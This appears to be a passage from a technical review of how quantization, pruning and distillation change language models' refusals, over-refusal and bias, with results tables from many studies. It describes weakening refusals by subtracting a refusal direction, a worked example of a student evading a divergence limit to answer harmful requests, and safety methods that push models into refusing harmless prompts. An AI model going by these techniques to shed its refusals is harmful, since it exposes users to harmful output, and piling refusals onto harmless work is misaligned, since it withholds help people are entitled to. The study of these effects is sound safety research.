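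Other repairs may still work when refusals are spread over many layers. Finer quantization scales, for example, apply to every layer, so they don't require knowing where refusals are located. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* lists them as ineffective for Yi-1.5-9B, but a scale for every 64 channels cut that model's losses at 3 bits from 19.9% to 5.4%. In one test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, finer scales increased the losses by 46%. The researchers attribute this to refusals being spread over many layers, but only 3 of the model's 32 layers lost more than 10% when quantized alone.

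With the recommended repairs, the nine main models still lost between 0.2% and 7.6% of their refusals. A developer who accepts a loss of at most 2% would have to reject seven of them at the precisions tested. Quantization can also make a model refuse safe prompts. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%.

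### Removing weights linked to unsafe answers

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes weights that it associates with harmful answers, instead of protecting the weights that produce refusals. The method collects safe and unsafe answers from the model itself and computes each weight's Wanda score (its size times the activity of its input) while the model writes them. It then divides each weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones. The weight's size appears in both scores and almost cancels out, so the ratio mainly reflects how much more active the input is during unsafe answers. An input that is three times as active during unsafe answers gives all its weights a ratio of about 3.

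The method removes 10% of the weights in one component at a time, such as the output matrix of an attention layer, and recomputes the scores after each removal. It compares several sequences of removals, favouring models that assign lower probability to unsafe answers and higher probability to safe ones, and stops after removing about 3% of all weights. This is too little to make the model much smaller, so the pruning is meant to improve safety more than to compress the model. The table gives results before and after pruning. The over-refusal test uses harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, and quality is a judge model's score out of 10.

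| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.17 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 → 3.83 | 21.0 → 41.0 | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.33 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.83 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.67 → 1.00 | 42.5 → 65.0 | 7.35 → 6.48 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.00 → 0.67 | 40.2 → 43.0 | 7.40 → 6.97 |
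| Llama-3-8B variant | 20.2 → 3.67 | 43.0 → 24.3 | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe answers fell sharply in every model. Over-refusal roughly doubled in Mistral-7B, and the pruned Gemma-7B refused almost two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Part of the safety gain therefore probably comes from refusing more prompts in general. The Llama variant is an exception, since its over-refusal rate also fell.

Si and colleagues may also undercount unsafe answers. They count an answer as unsafe only if a classifier flags it and it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The list includes the word "illegal", so an answer that warns that something is illegal and then explains how to do it would count as safe.

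The number of weights removed is a poor predictor of how pruning affects a model. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of Mistral-7B's weights evenly in a single pass, 11.2% of its answers were unsafe and its quality score fell to 2.70. Patel and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing as little as 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety. A rule limiting pruning to 3% of the weights would allow all of these models.

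## Distillation with a limit on divergence from the teacher

A distilled student has its own weights, so a developer cannot protect the weights that carried refusals in the teacher. The developer can still limit how far the student's outputs diverge from the teacher's. In *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Zimmer, Ji and colleagues train students to solve mathematics problems under such a limit.

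They argue that minimizing divergence alone can lead a small student to copy reasoning it is too small to complete. Rewarding only correct answers can reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to produce the right answer. One test question was what percentage of a 300-foot whale's length four 45-inch fish add up to. The fish measure 15 feet in total, so the answer is 5%. A student trained only on rewards divided 15 by 315, got 4.76%, and rounded it to 5, which counts as correct.

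### Writing an answer as a constrained decision process

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step choice, and a constrained one adds a cost and a limit on it. For text generation, its parts are:

- **State** sₜ: the prompt and the answer so far.
- **Action** aₜ: the next token, which joins the text to form the next state.
- **Reward** R: 1 at the end of a correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
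- **Cost** C(sₜ): the divergence KL(π(·|sₜ) ‖ μ(·|sₜ)) between the next-token probabilities of the student π and the teacher μ.

The student writes the answers during training, so the cost measures divergence on the student's own text. With a tolerance d, the problem is

maximize E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ C(sₜ)] ≤ d.

Zimmer and colleagues enforce the limit with a running budget, an idea from Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, who used it to limit safety costs in simulated pendulums and robots. The budget z starts at d and falls by the divergence at each token:

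z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − C(sₜ).

The student receives the ordinary reward while z is at least zero. Once z is negative, the student receives −(n + φ(sₜ)) instead, where n is a large constant and φ is the divergence at the current position. Zimmer and colleagues set d to 0.35 and n to 20.

Suppose the question is how many of 12 pens are left after someone takes 5, and the student writes "12 − 5 = 7". The divergences in this example are invented.

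| Token | Budget before | Divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| − | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 |
| = | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.03 | 0.02 | −20.02 |
| End of answer | −0.05 | 0.01 | −20.01 |

The student's predictions differ sharply from the teacher's just before the equals sign, which uses up the budget. The answer is correct but earns −40.03. If the divergence at that position had been 0.10, the total would have been 0.30 and the answer would have earned 1.

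The φ term matters most early in training. The underlying algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. If all of them exceeded the limit and received exactly −20, GRPO would have no difference to learn from. This would happen very often at first, because only 0.1% to 3.4% of the untrained Qwen student's test answers were within the limit.

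### Why the student needs no budget counter

Sootla and colleagues add the remaining safety budget to a robot's state because its position and speed don't show how much of the budget it has already used. Doing the same in distillation would require the developer to keep running the large teacher model in deployment to score every token.

Zimmer and colleagues avoid this because a language model's state already contains the whole text. For a fixed student and teacher, the text "12 − 5 =" determines the four divergences and therefore the current budget, −0.03. Storing that number separately adds no information, so the best policy with a counter is no better than the best policy without one. Without the counter, the teacher is needed only in training.

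This equivalence holds for ideal policies, which can be any function of the text. A real student can't see the teacher's probabilities, so it has to learn to recognize when it has drifted from them. When Sootla and colleagues removed the counter in one pendulum task, the controller became overcautious. It left much of its budget unused and performed the task worse. A language model may do better because it can see the whole history, which their controllers couldn't.

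### What almost-sure satisfaction assumes

The main theorem is that if the problem with an infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite value, that policy stays within the budget with probability 1. This follows because any answer that exceeds the budget has a value of minus infinity, so a policy with any chance of producing one would have an average value of minus infinity.

The first assumption is that some policy can meet the limit. If none can, no penalty will change that, although Zimmer and colleagues call the assumption mild because a large enough n discourages violations. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, a limit on a language model's average safety cost. The multiplier rose sharply as the limit tightened to −4.5, and at −5 the base model could not meet it.

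The second assumption is that n tends to infinity. With a finite penalty, the optimal student can still exceed the budget. Suppose n = 20, applied once to each answer that exceeds the budget, and a riskier style of reasoning adds 10 percentage points to the share of correct answers within the budget but exceeds it 0.4% of the time. The expected gain is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.08, so the optimal student takes the risk. Raising n to 100 would reverse this, but n can also be too large. In Sootla and colleagues' tests, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme runs, while values of 10,000 and above produced more of them, probably for numerical reasons.

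Even an infinite penalty would not make the guarantee apply to an ordinary language model. Its output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so a student that samples without restrictions could produce any string. It would therefore have to stay within the budget on every string, even nonsensical ones, to have zero probability of exceeding it.

The theory has two further gaps. First, the original problem limits the average divergence, whereas the penalty applies to each answer. Two equally common answers with divergences of 0.1 and 0.6 average 0.35, which meets the average limit, but the second answer breaks the per-answer limit. A policy that is optimal under the stricter per-answer limit may therefore earn less reward than the original problem allows, although according to the theorem it is optimal for both. Second, the cost depends on the student, which changes during training,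 while the standard results assume a cost that depends only on the state and action. Zimmer and colleagues treat the student as fixed while it writes each answer, but this doesn't obviously cover the search for the best student.

The theorem therefore gives no compliance rate for a trained student. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) likewise describes *Sauté RL* as guaranteeing that the optimal values converge as the penalty grows.

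### Results on mathematics problems

Zimmer and colleagues distilled a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model into a 1.5-billion-parameter one using GSM8K, and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into a 3-billion-parameter one using MATH, a set of competition problems. They tested both students on GSM8K, MATH and GSM-Symbolic, which varies the names and numbers in GSM8K questions.

The comparison methods included GRPO with only the task reward, GKD with only the divergence, and a combination of the two with a fixed penalty weight λ. A language model compared pairs of solutions for reasoning quality, and a method's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. The table averages the results over the three test sets.

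| Student and method | Correct answers (%) | Reasoning wins (%) | Within limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, limit of 0.35 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 95.8 |
| Reward only | 61.7 | 15.5 | 54.4 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.01 | 59.2 | 32.0 | 93.8 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.1 | 57.6 | 21.3 | 95.0 |
| Divergence only | 56.4 | 26.1 | 94.6 |
| Llama, limit of 0.35 | 30.7 | 42.8 | 97.9 |
| Reward only | 37.0 | 26.9 | 2.8 |
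| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.01 | 36.8 | 32.2 | 82.4 |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 0.1 | 37.7 | 30.0 | 93.8 |
| Divergence only | 31.0 | 32.8 | 96.6 |

The constrained students met the limit most often, but only about one percentage point more often than students trained on divergence alone. On Llama, the constraint also lowered accuracy a lot. The constrained student got 38.4% of GSM8K answers right, compared with 53.4% for the student trained with a fixed penalty of 0.1, which kept 92.6% of its answers within the limit.

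The gain in reasoning quality is much larger, though part of it may come from presentation, since the judge's published verdicts cover clarity and structure as well as errors. In a later experiment by the same group, a judge checked each solution separately for errors. A constrained Qwen student gave correct answers with sound reasoning on 30.0% of MATH problems, compared with 27.5% for a student trained on reward alone and 29.5% for one trained with the best fixed penalty.

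It is also unclear whether the reported divergences are totals or per-token averages. The formulas add up the divergence over all tokens, but the Qwen student's average of about 0.15 would then be only 0.00075 per token in a 200-token answer, which is implausibly low for a student about a fifth of the teacher's size. The figures are more likely per-token averages. Low divergence on later tokens can bring an average back under the limit but can't reduce a total.

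Zimmer and colleagues tested only one tolerance, which they chose after preliminary runs that minimized divergence alone. They also did not compare their method with one that updates a Lagrange multiplier, which they think requires too much computation for large models. The need for extra computation is doubtful, since the fixed-penalty runs already compute the teacher's probabilities and take about as long. Instability may be a better reason to avoid updating the multiplier.

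### Limiting every prefix of an answer

Because every token adds to the total, a fixed budget penalizes long answers. Averaging over the whole answer removes that bias but lets a student offset a serious error with many predictable tokens. Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, therefore limit the average at every point in the answer:

max over T of (1/T) Σ −log μ(aₜ|sₜ) ≤ d, where the sum covers the first T tokens.

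The constraint now uses the negative log of the probability that the teacher gives to the chosen token. This quantity doesn't depend on the student, which closes one of the gaps in the earlier theory. With the limit d set to log 4 (about 1.39), the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities must stay at or above 25% from the first token onwards.

The limit is strict early in an answer and loose later. The first token may diverge from the teacher by at most 1.39, but after 99 tokens with no divergence, the hundredth could diverge by 139, which is no limit in practice.

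Nearly all answers met the limit during training, but as with the pruned image classifiers, this did not guarantee that the students would meet it on new data. On test problems, students trained with d = log 2 met that limit in 86.6% of answers for Qwen on MATH, 62.6% for Llama on MATH and 60.4% for Qwen on GSM-Symbolic. In the last case, a student trained with the looser limit of log 4 met the log 2 limit more often, in 83.9% of answers.

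### Closeness as a stand-in for safety

Neither experiment measured safety, and all the training prompts were mathematics or programming problems. A developer might still hope that a student close to a safe teacher would also be safe, but would first need a teacher without serious faults.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm and another to avoid it when an operational goal conflicts with human welfare. They then distilled each copy into smaller models using ordinary questions unrelated to safety. In one test, students sampled their own answers and minimized the same kind of divergence as in Zimmer and colleagues' work. A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided the harmful option in 28.4% of scenarios with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. A Granite student avoided it in 33.4% and 42.5%.

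A student does not always pick up its teacher's traits. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a teacher had instructions to speak only Spanish, but a student trained on its own answers with the same kind of divergence did not pick up the habit. This is reassuring about unwanted traits, but worrying because refusals might also fail to transfer. A student's own text can also lead the teacher to continue an answer it would not have started.

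This leaves room for a student to answer many more harmful requests than its teacher. Suppose a teacher begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and that "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer. A student that says "Sure" 17% of the time has a divergence of 0.34 at the first token. If it matches the teacher from then on, every answer stays within a total limit of 0.35, yet the student answers 17 times as many harmful requests. If the limit of 0.35 applies to the average per token, a student could say "Sure" every time. Its first-token divergence would be log 100, or 4.6, which is 0.023 per token over a 200-token answer. The limit on every prefix would catch this, since "Sure" contributes 4.6 as a first token and the limit is 1.39, but only if the training prompts included such requests.

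A cautious teacher can cause the opposite problem. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as teacher and student, but gave the teacher written safety principles. Training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to stay close to this teacher raised its score on one safety test from 68.6% to 99.5%. However, its win rate against the original model on helpfulness fell to 25%, where 50% would mean no change. The principles made the teacher's answers shorter and more cautious, and the student exaggerated this. Wen and colleagues improved the balance between safety and helpfulness by first training the model on a mixture of safe and fuller answers, but they did not set a limit on harm or over-refusal.

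### Budgets for harm itself

A different measure of divergence would protect rare behaviour better. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) limits the largest log ratio between a model's probability for any text and a safe model's, using a running budget whose unused portion carries forward. With a total budget of K, no text can be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. If K is log 2 and the safe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the other model can give them at most 2% of the time. The method was designed to reduce copying of copyrighted text. It enforces the limit during generation, so the safe model has to run alongside the other model.

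Other researchers build a safety cost directly into the decision process. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tracks a safety budget during generation without changing the model's weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to adapt to new tasks within a safety budget, but "distillation" there means learning from records of other agents' training, and the aim is not a smaller language model.

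The closest match for language models is *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images. It maximizes a reward for safe and useful answers subject to

E_harmful[p_h] ≤ ε_h and E_benign[p_r] ≤ ε_r.

Here p_h is a scoring model's probability that an answer gives real help with a harmful request, and p_r is its probability that an answer declines a harmless one. The method trains with GRPO, as Zimmer and colleagues do, and updates each limit's multiplier after every training step. The limits apply to the scoring model's verdicts on training prompts, so errors in those verdicts affect the result.

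No one appears to have published a language-model distillation with a safety cost in this form. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) distils from a teacher that learned safety during pre-training, but combines safety and general ability with a fixed weight. A developer could instead minimize divergence from the teacher subject to the two limits above. The student would then learn general ability from the teacher, but the limit on harm would take priority wherever the teacher gave harmful answers.

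## Safety and fairness objectives in distillation

The student in distillation is often a small chat model that has already had safety training. A developer who uses distillation to make it more useful on ordinary tasks may assume that it will still refuse harmful requests, because none of the training data concerns harm.

### Refusals lost on harmless tasks

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* covers three teacher-student pairs of chat models, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The training data were 15,000 general instructions. The loss gave equal weight to matching the reference answers and matching the teacher's probabilities. It had no safety term, and the researchers set no minimum for refusals.

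They also varied the prompt template. Chat models use special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Some students trained with these markers and others on the same text without them. In the main tests, every student received prompts with the markers, as it would in use. SORRY-Bench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests, and the table gives the share that each student answered. The last column gives usefulness, measured by how much the answers overlap with reference answers.

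| Student | Training | SORRY-Bench (%) | HarmBench (%) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B | Before distillation | 26.7 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| | Plain text | 27.4 | 29.8 | 24.8 |
| | Chat markers | 30.9 | 39.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma, 2B | Before distillation | 16.0 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| | Plain text | 19.2 | 14.3 | 23.6 |
| | Chat markers | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, 3B | Before distillation | 36.3 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
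| | Plain text | 34.9 | 17.8 | 24.0 |
| | Chat markers | 41.0 | 30.8 | 29.0 |

Students trained with chat markers became more useful but answered more harmful requests. Training on plain text weakened safety much less in Gemma and Qwen, but it still more than doubled Llama's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench.

The researchers then gave the teacher and the student different prompt formats. When only one of the two models used chat markers, Llama's HarmBench rate stayed close to its starting point, at 11.4% in one case and 13.4% in the other. They conclude that the student's format matters most. But the results fit better with the damage depending on whether the two formats match, since Llama also refused less often when both models used plain text. A student may learn less of everything from a teacher that receives the prompt in a different format.

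Training on plain text also shifts some of the loss of safety to prompts without the markers, a format that most users never see but that anyone who downloads the weights can use. On these prompts, the Gemma student trained on plain text answered 34.8% of HarmBench requests, compared with 17.8% before distillation and 27.6% for the student trained with markers. Training on an equal mix of the two formats gave Llama nearly all of the gain in usefulness and a HarmBench rate of 23.1%, lower than with either format alone, but it raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate to 38.9%.

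Rotation of the internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones was an unreliable warning sign, as Kadadekar also found for quantized models. The direction rotated substantially in students trained with markers (a cosine of 0.53 to 0.75 with the original direction). It barely moved in the Llama student trained on plain text (a cosine of 0.97), even though that student's HarmBench rate rose by 18 points.

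### Training on a safer teacher's answers

A developer could instead put harmful prompts in the training data and have the student copy a safer teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ten languages because safety training mostly uses English. OpenAI's o1-mini answered about 28,000 prompts from a multilingual safety collection. Three students trained on the text of its answers rather than its probabilities, which OpenAI does not release.

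The researchers then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of these prompts. The table shows results for students trained on all the teacher's answers and for students trained only on its simple refusals. Mathematics scores are for GSM8K.

| Student | Unsafe before (%) | All answers (%) | Simple refusals (%) | Maths before (%) | All answers (%) | Simple refusals (%) |
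|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

All three students became less safe after copying the safer teacher, although the rise in Llama's rate could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.73 across repeated runs). The rate also rose in larger students, by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 6.8 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and only 0.9 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3.

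Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the decline in safety to answers that discuss a sensitive subject while remaining safe, such as a careful account of a controversial historical event or a tactful way out of an unsafe role-play. A judge model classed 33% of the teacher's answers as this kind and 57% as simple refusals. A small student may learn to engage with sensitive subjects without learning where to stop. Training on the simple refusals alone left Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, but Gemma was still more than twice as likely to give an unsafe answer.

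They also blame general forgetting, which the fall in mathematics scores seems to support. But those scores fell about as far in the students that became safer, so forgetting of that kind does not by itself remove refusals. A student trained only on refusals may also refuse harmless requests, which neither the jailbreak test nor the mathematics test would detect. The filter determines what goes into the training data but does not set a limit on the student's unsafe rate.

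### How much of a weakened refusal a student inherits

Careless fine-tuning or tampering can weaken a teacher's refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that weakness reaches a student trained only on harmless text. They found the refusal direction in two 7-billion-parameter chat models and subtracted it from the models' internal activity at several strengths. Each weakened teacher answered the same set of up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on its answers.

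They define the transfer ratio as

τ = (student's harmful-answer rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate),

where the control student learned from the original teacher. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the weakness, and 1 means that it inherited all of it. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each model answered, with the transfer ratio below each pair. The columns run from no subtraction to the strongest.

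| Model | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 teacher (%) | 1 | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama-2 student (%) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama-2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher (%) | 4 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 student (%) | 6 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama students kept almost all their refusals until their teacher had lost nearly all of its own, while the Qwen students' refusals fell steadily as their teacher's did. Limiting the teacher's rate of harmful answers is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the student's. A developer who lets the student answer 10% of harmful prompts could use the Llama teacher that answers 45% of them, but not the Qwen teacher that answers 23%. Inspecting the distillation prompts would not reveal the problem, because they were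 all harmless.

These rates are rough because they come from 100 prompts; the 95% interval for the Llama student's 25% rate runs from 17.5% to 34.3%. König and colleagues also did not subtract a random direction for comparison, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the teacher in any way. Each student was a copy of its teacher's original model, and they cite earlier work suggesting that such transfer may fail between models with different bases, so a student from another family might inherit less. The study measures the effect but does not propose a remedy or set a level.

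### Distilling from a teacher that refuses everything

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, add the refusal direction to a model instead of subtracting it, and use the result as a teacher. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts, and add it at one layer of the model. The steered model then refuses almost everything, including at least 96% of harmless requests.
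2. Let the steered model respond to harmless prompts, and find the 50 tokens whose probability the steering most consistently raises. They include "Sorry", "illegal" and "harmful".
3. Train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, on its own answers to 100 harmful prompts. The loss covers only those 50 tokens.

At each position in an answer, the loss is

Σ p_student(v) log(p_student(v) / p_teacher(v)), summed over the 50 tokens v.

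This sum covers only part of the vocabulary, so unlike a full KL divergence, it is not lowest when the student matches the teacher. Suppose "Sorry" is the only token in the set and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.90. The loss is zero if the student matches the teacher, −0.33 if the student gives it 0.33, and −0.22 if the student gives it 0.10. The loss is lowest when the student's probability is 1/e, or 37%, of the teacher's, so a student that already gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60 would learn to say it less often. Training lasts only about 25 updates, which may keep most students from reaching this minimum.

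Li and colleagues also tried rescaling the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which turns the loss into a proper divergence. This cut Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 0.2% but lowered its general ability by 3 points. The table gives results without rescaling, when the model always picks its most likely token. The rate of harmful answers is averaged over seven tests and general ability over five. The last column gives refusals of 805 ordinary requests.

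| Model | Harmful answers (%) | General ability | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 → 0.91 | 71.7 → 71.4 | 2.24 → 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 → 1.48 | 68.9 → 69.2 | 1.37 → 2.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 → 4.06 | 63.6 → 62.9 | 2.11 → 2.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 → 3.54 | 63.6 → 63.2 | 1.61 → 1.24 |

The two Qwen models became much safer with little loss of general ability, while Llama-3-8B hardly changed. The student evidently did not learn to refuse everything as its teacher does, although the Qwen models refused 14 and 11 more of the 805 ordinary requests than before. These requests were not chosen to look suspicious, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The loss of ability also depends on how the model's output is sampled. When Llama-3.2-3B's words were drawn at random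 in proportion to their probabilities, its general ability score fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 35.4% to 23.8%.

The choice of tokens matters. When Li and colleagues selected them from the unsteered Llama-3-8B's answers, most were line breaks. After the model was trained on this set, its compliance on one jailbreak test rose from 1% to 75%.

SafeSteer does not let the developer set an acceptable rate of harmful answers. The rate depends on the steering, the token set and the learning rate, and the developer has to measure it afterwards. The method also does not compress the model, because the student is as large as the original. A developer could apply it to a small student after ordinary distillation if the student still refuses often enough to yield a refusal direction. MoCAN, one of the methods SafeSteer was compared with, does maximize reward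 subject to a constraint. On Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced harmful answers further than SafeSteer did, to 2.7%, but lost 5.8 points of general ability.

### Correcting the teacher's probabilities for bias

Fairness researchers had already tried changing what the student learns from. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) distilled GPT-2 into a student with half as many layers. For each training sentence, they made a copy with the gendered words swapped, such as "he" for "she" and "father" for "mother". They ran the teacher on both versions and combined its predictions.

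Suppose the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.30 and "doctor" 0.10 after "She works as a", but 0.06 and 0.30 after "He works as a". Averaging the two predictions gives 0.18 for "nurse" and 0.20 for "doctor", and the student is trained to predict these probabilities after both phrases. Another version takes the larger of each word's two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gupta and colleagues also added the gender-swapped sentences to the training data, because the student learns directly from the training text too, and that text has its own biases.

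To measure bias, they had each model continue sentences about 18 groups of professions and counted the continuations that leaned male or female. The score is the smaller count divided by the larger, so 1 means the counts are equal and 0.5 means one is twice the other.

| Model | Average score | Worst profession group | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.56 | 0.31 | 25.2 |
| Ordinary student | 0.49 | 0.24 | 40.9 |
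| Combined probabilities (larger of each pair) | 0.57 | 0.31 | 41.1 |
| Swapped sentences | 0.75 | 0.50 | 40.9 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 | 41.7 |
| Ordinary student, then fine-tuned on swapped sentences | 0.87 | 0.63 | 41.6 |

Combining the teacher's probabilities did little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the swapped sentences. Correcting the bias during distillation was only slightly better than correcting it afterwards. The improvement also did not carry over to classifiers that predict people's professions from their biographies. Whichever student Gupta and colleagues built the classifier on, its accuracy differed between men and women by about 10 points. Deleting the gendered words from the biographies reduced the difference to 6.6 points. The method is meant to produce equal treatment but does not require the student to reach a particular score.

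Delobelle and Berendt (2022), in *Fair Distillation*, use a stricter rule. Their teachers, BERT and a related Dutch model, predict missing words in sentences. If the teacher gives "He" a probability of 0.60 and "She" 0.20 in "___ is a doctor", the method replaces both with their mean, 0.40, before the student learns from them. This makes the two probabilities exactly equal in the training target but does not guarantee that they will be equal in the student, which can miss the target and also learns from the original, uncorrected text.

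One of their bias scores compares how strongly a model links "he" and "she" with well-paid jobs, and positive values mean more stereotyping. In English, ordinary distillation lowered the score from 1.16 to −0.27 and distillation with the rule lowered it to −0.16, so the rule made little difference. In Dutch, ordinary distillation lowered it from 1.13 to −0.45, but with the rule it was 1.14. They explain that this score discounts a model's overall preference for "he", which is what the rule corrects. A measure that includes this preference did improve. The Dutch teacher ranked "she" above "he" for one profession, and the student trained with the rule did so for 15.

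The rule may also have reduced accuracy. On film reviews, the English student scored 85.5%, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary distilled model, though the student had fewer fine-tuning examples.

### One penalty instead of two

A year earlier, *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) addressed the same problem in image classifiers. Simply adding one penalty to the loss for differing from the teacher and another for treating groups differently creates a conflict when the teacher is biased. The first penalty encourages the student to copy the bias that the second is meant to remove, and the developer has to tune the weights of both.

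Their method uses one term that serves both purposes. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it decides on a class. For each class y, they pool the teacher's features over all groups and pull the student's features for every group a towards that shared target:

Σ_y Σ_a D²(teacher's features for y, student's features for y and a).

D measures the distance between two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. Pooling should dilute whatever is specific to one group, such as skin colour, and keep what the groups have in common.

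Suppose there is one class with two groups, and D is the difference between average features. The teacher's averages are 1.0 and 3.0, so the target is 2.0. If the student's averages are 1.2 and 2.6, the term is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.0, and the groups are 1.4 apart. Jung and colleagues prove an inequality that, for two groups, limits the squared distance between them to twice the term, here 2.0. Reducing the term therefore brings the groups closer together and the student closer to the teacher.

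The table gives accuracy, followed by the largest difference in accuracy between two groups within any class. In CIFAR-10S, the groups are colour and greyscale pictures. In UTKFace, the task is to predict age and the groups are ethnicities. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether someone is labelled attractive and the groups are men and women.

| Method | CIFAR-10S | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
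| Teacher | 79.6 / 31.3 | 74.5 / 39.3 | 78.3 / 21.8 |
| Ordinary distillation | 80.3 / 34.1 | 76.2 / 41.3 | 78.6 / 22.5 |
| Two penalties | 79.3 / 33.3 | 69.5 / 32.5 | 80.3 / 4.1 |
| One penalty | 82.8 / 6.1 | 74.7 / 28.5 | 80.2 / 5.9 |
| One penalty, without the teacher | 82.5 / 6.2 | 72.4 / 35.0 | 79.8 / 3.0 |

The single term clearly beat two penalties on the first two datasets, but two penalties did slightly better on both measures on CelebA. UTKFace was the only dataset where the teacher contributed much. Part of the improvement also comes from training on batches with equal numbers of examples from each group. On CIFAR-10S, balanced batches alone reduced the difference to 7.1 points.

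This fairness term is a fixed penalty. Jung and colleagues chose its weight to make the difference in accuracy between groups as small as possible, but a difference of 28.5 points remained on UTKFace. A developer could turn the penalty into a constraint by setting a tolerance. The constraint would limit how far apart the groups' features could be, but it would not directly limit the difference in accuracy. The student in these experiments also had the same architecture as its teacher, so the results don't show whether the method works when the student is smaller.

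These experiments gave conflicting results on how ordinary distillation affects bias. Distillation increased the differences between groups in all three image datasets and made GPT-2's continuations more lopsided, but it reduced one measure of stereotyping in BERT. Later results are also mixed. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2025 in which the effects varied between classes or subgroups.

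### Reporting what distillation loses

Wang argues that researchers too often assume a student model has kept its teacher's abilities because it has kept the teacher's score. A student that roughly matches its teacher on the main score may have lost another ability, such as refusing only when it should. Wang defines this loss as the average distance between teacher and student on inputs where the ability matters, for example harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. In one study of distilled code models, a test of this kind found up to 62% behavioural discrepancies that accuracy had not revealed.

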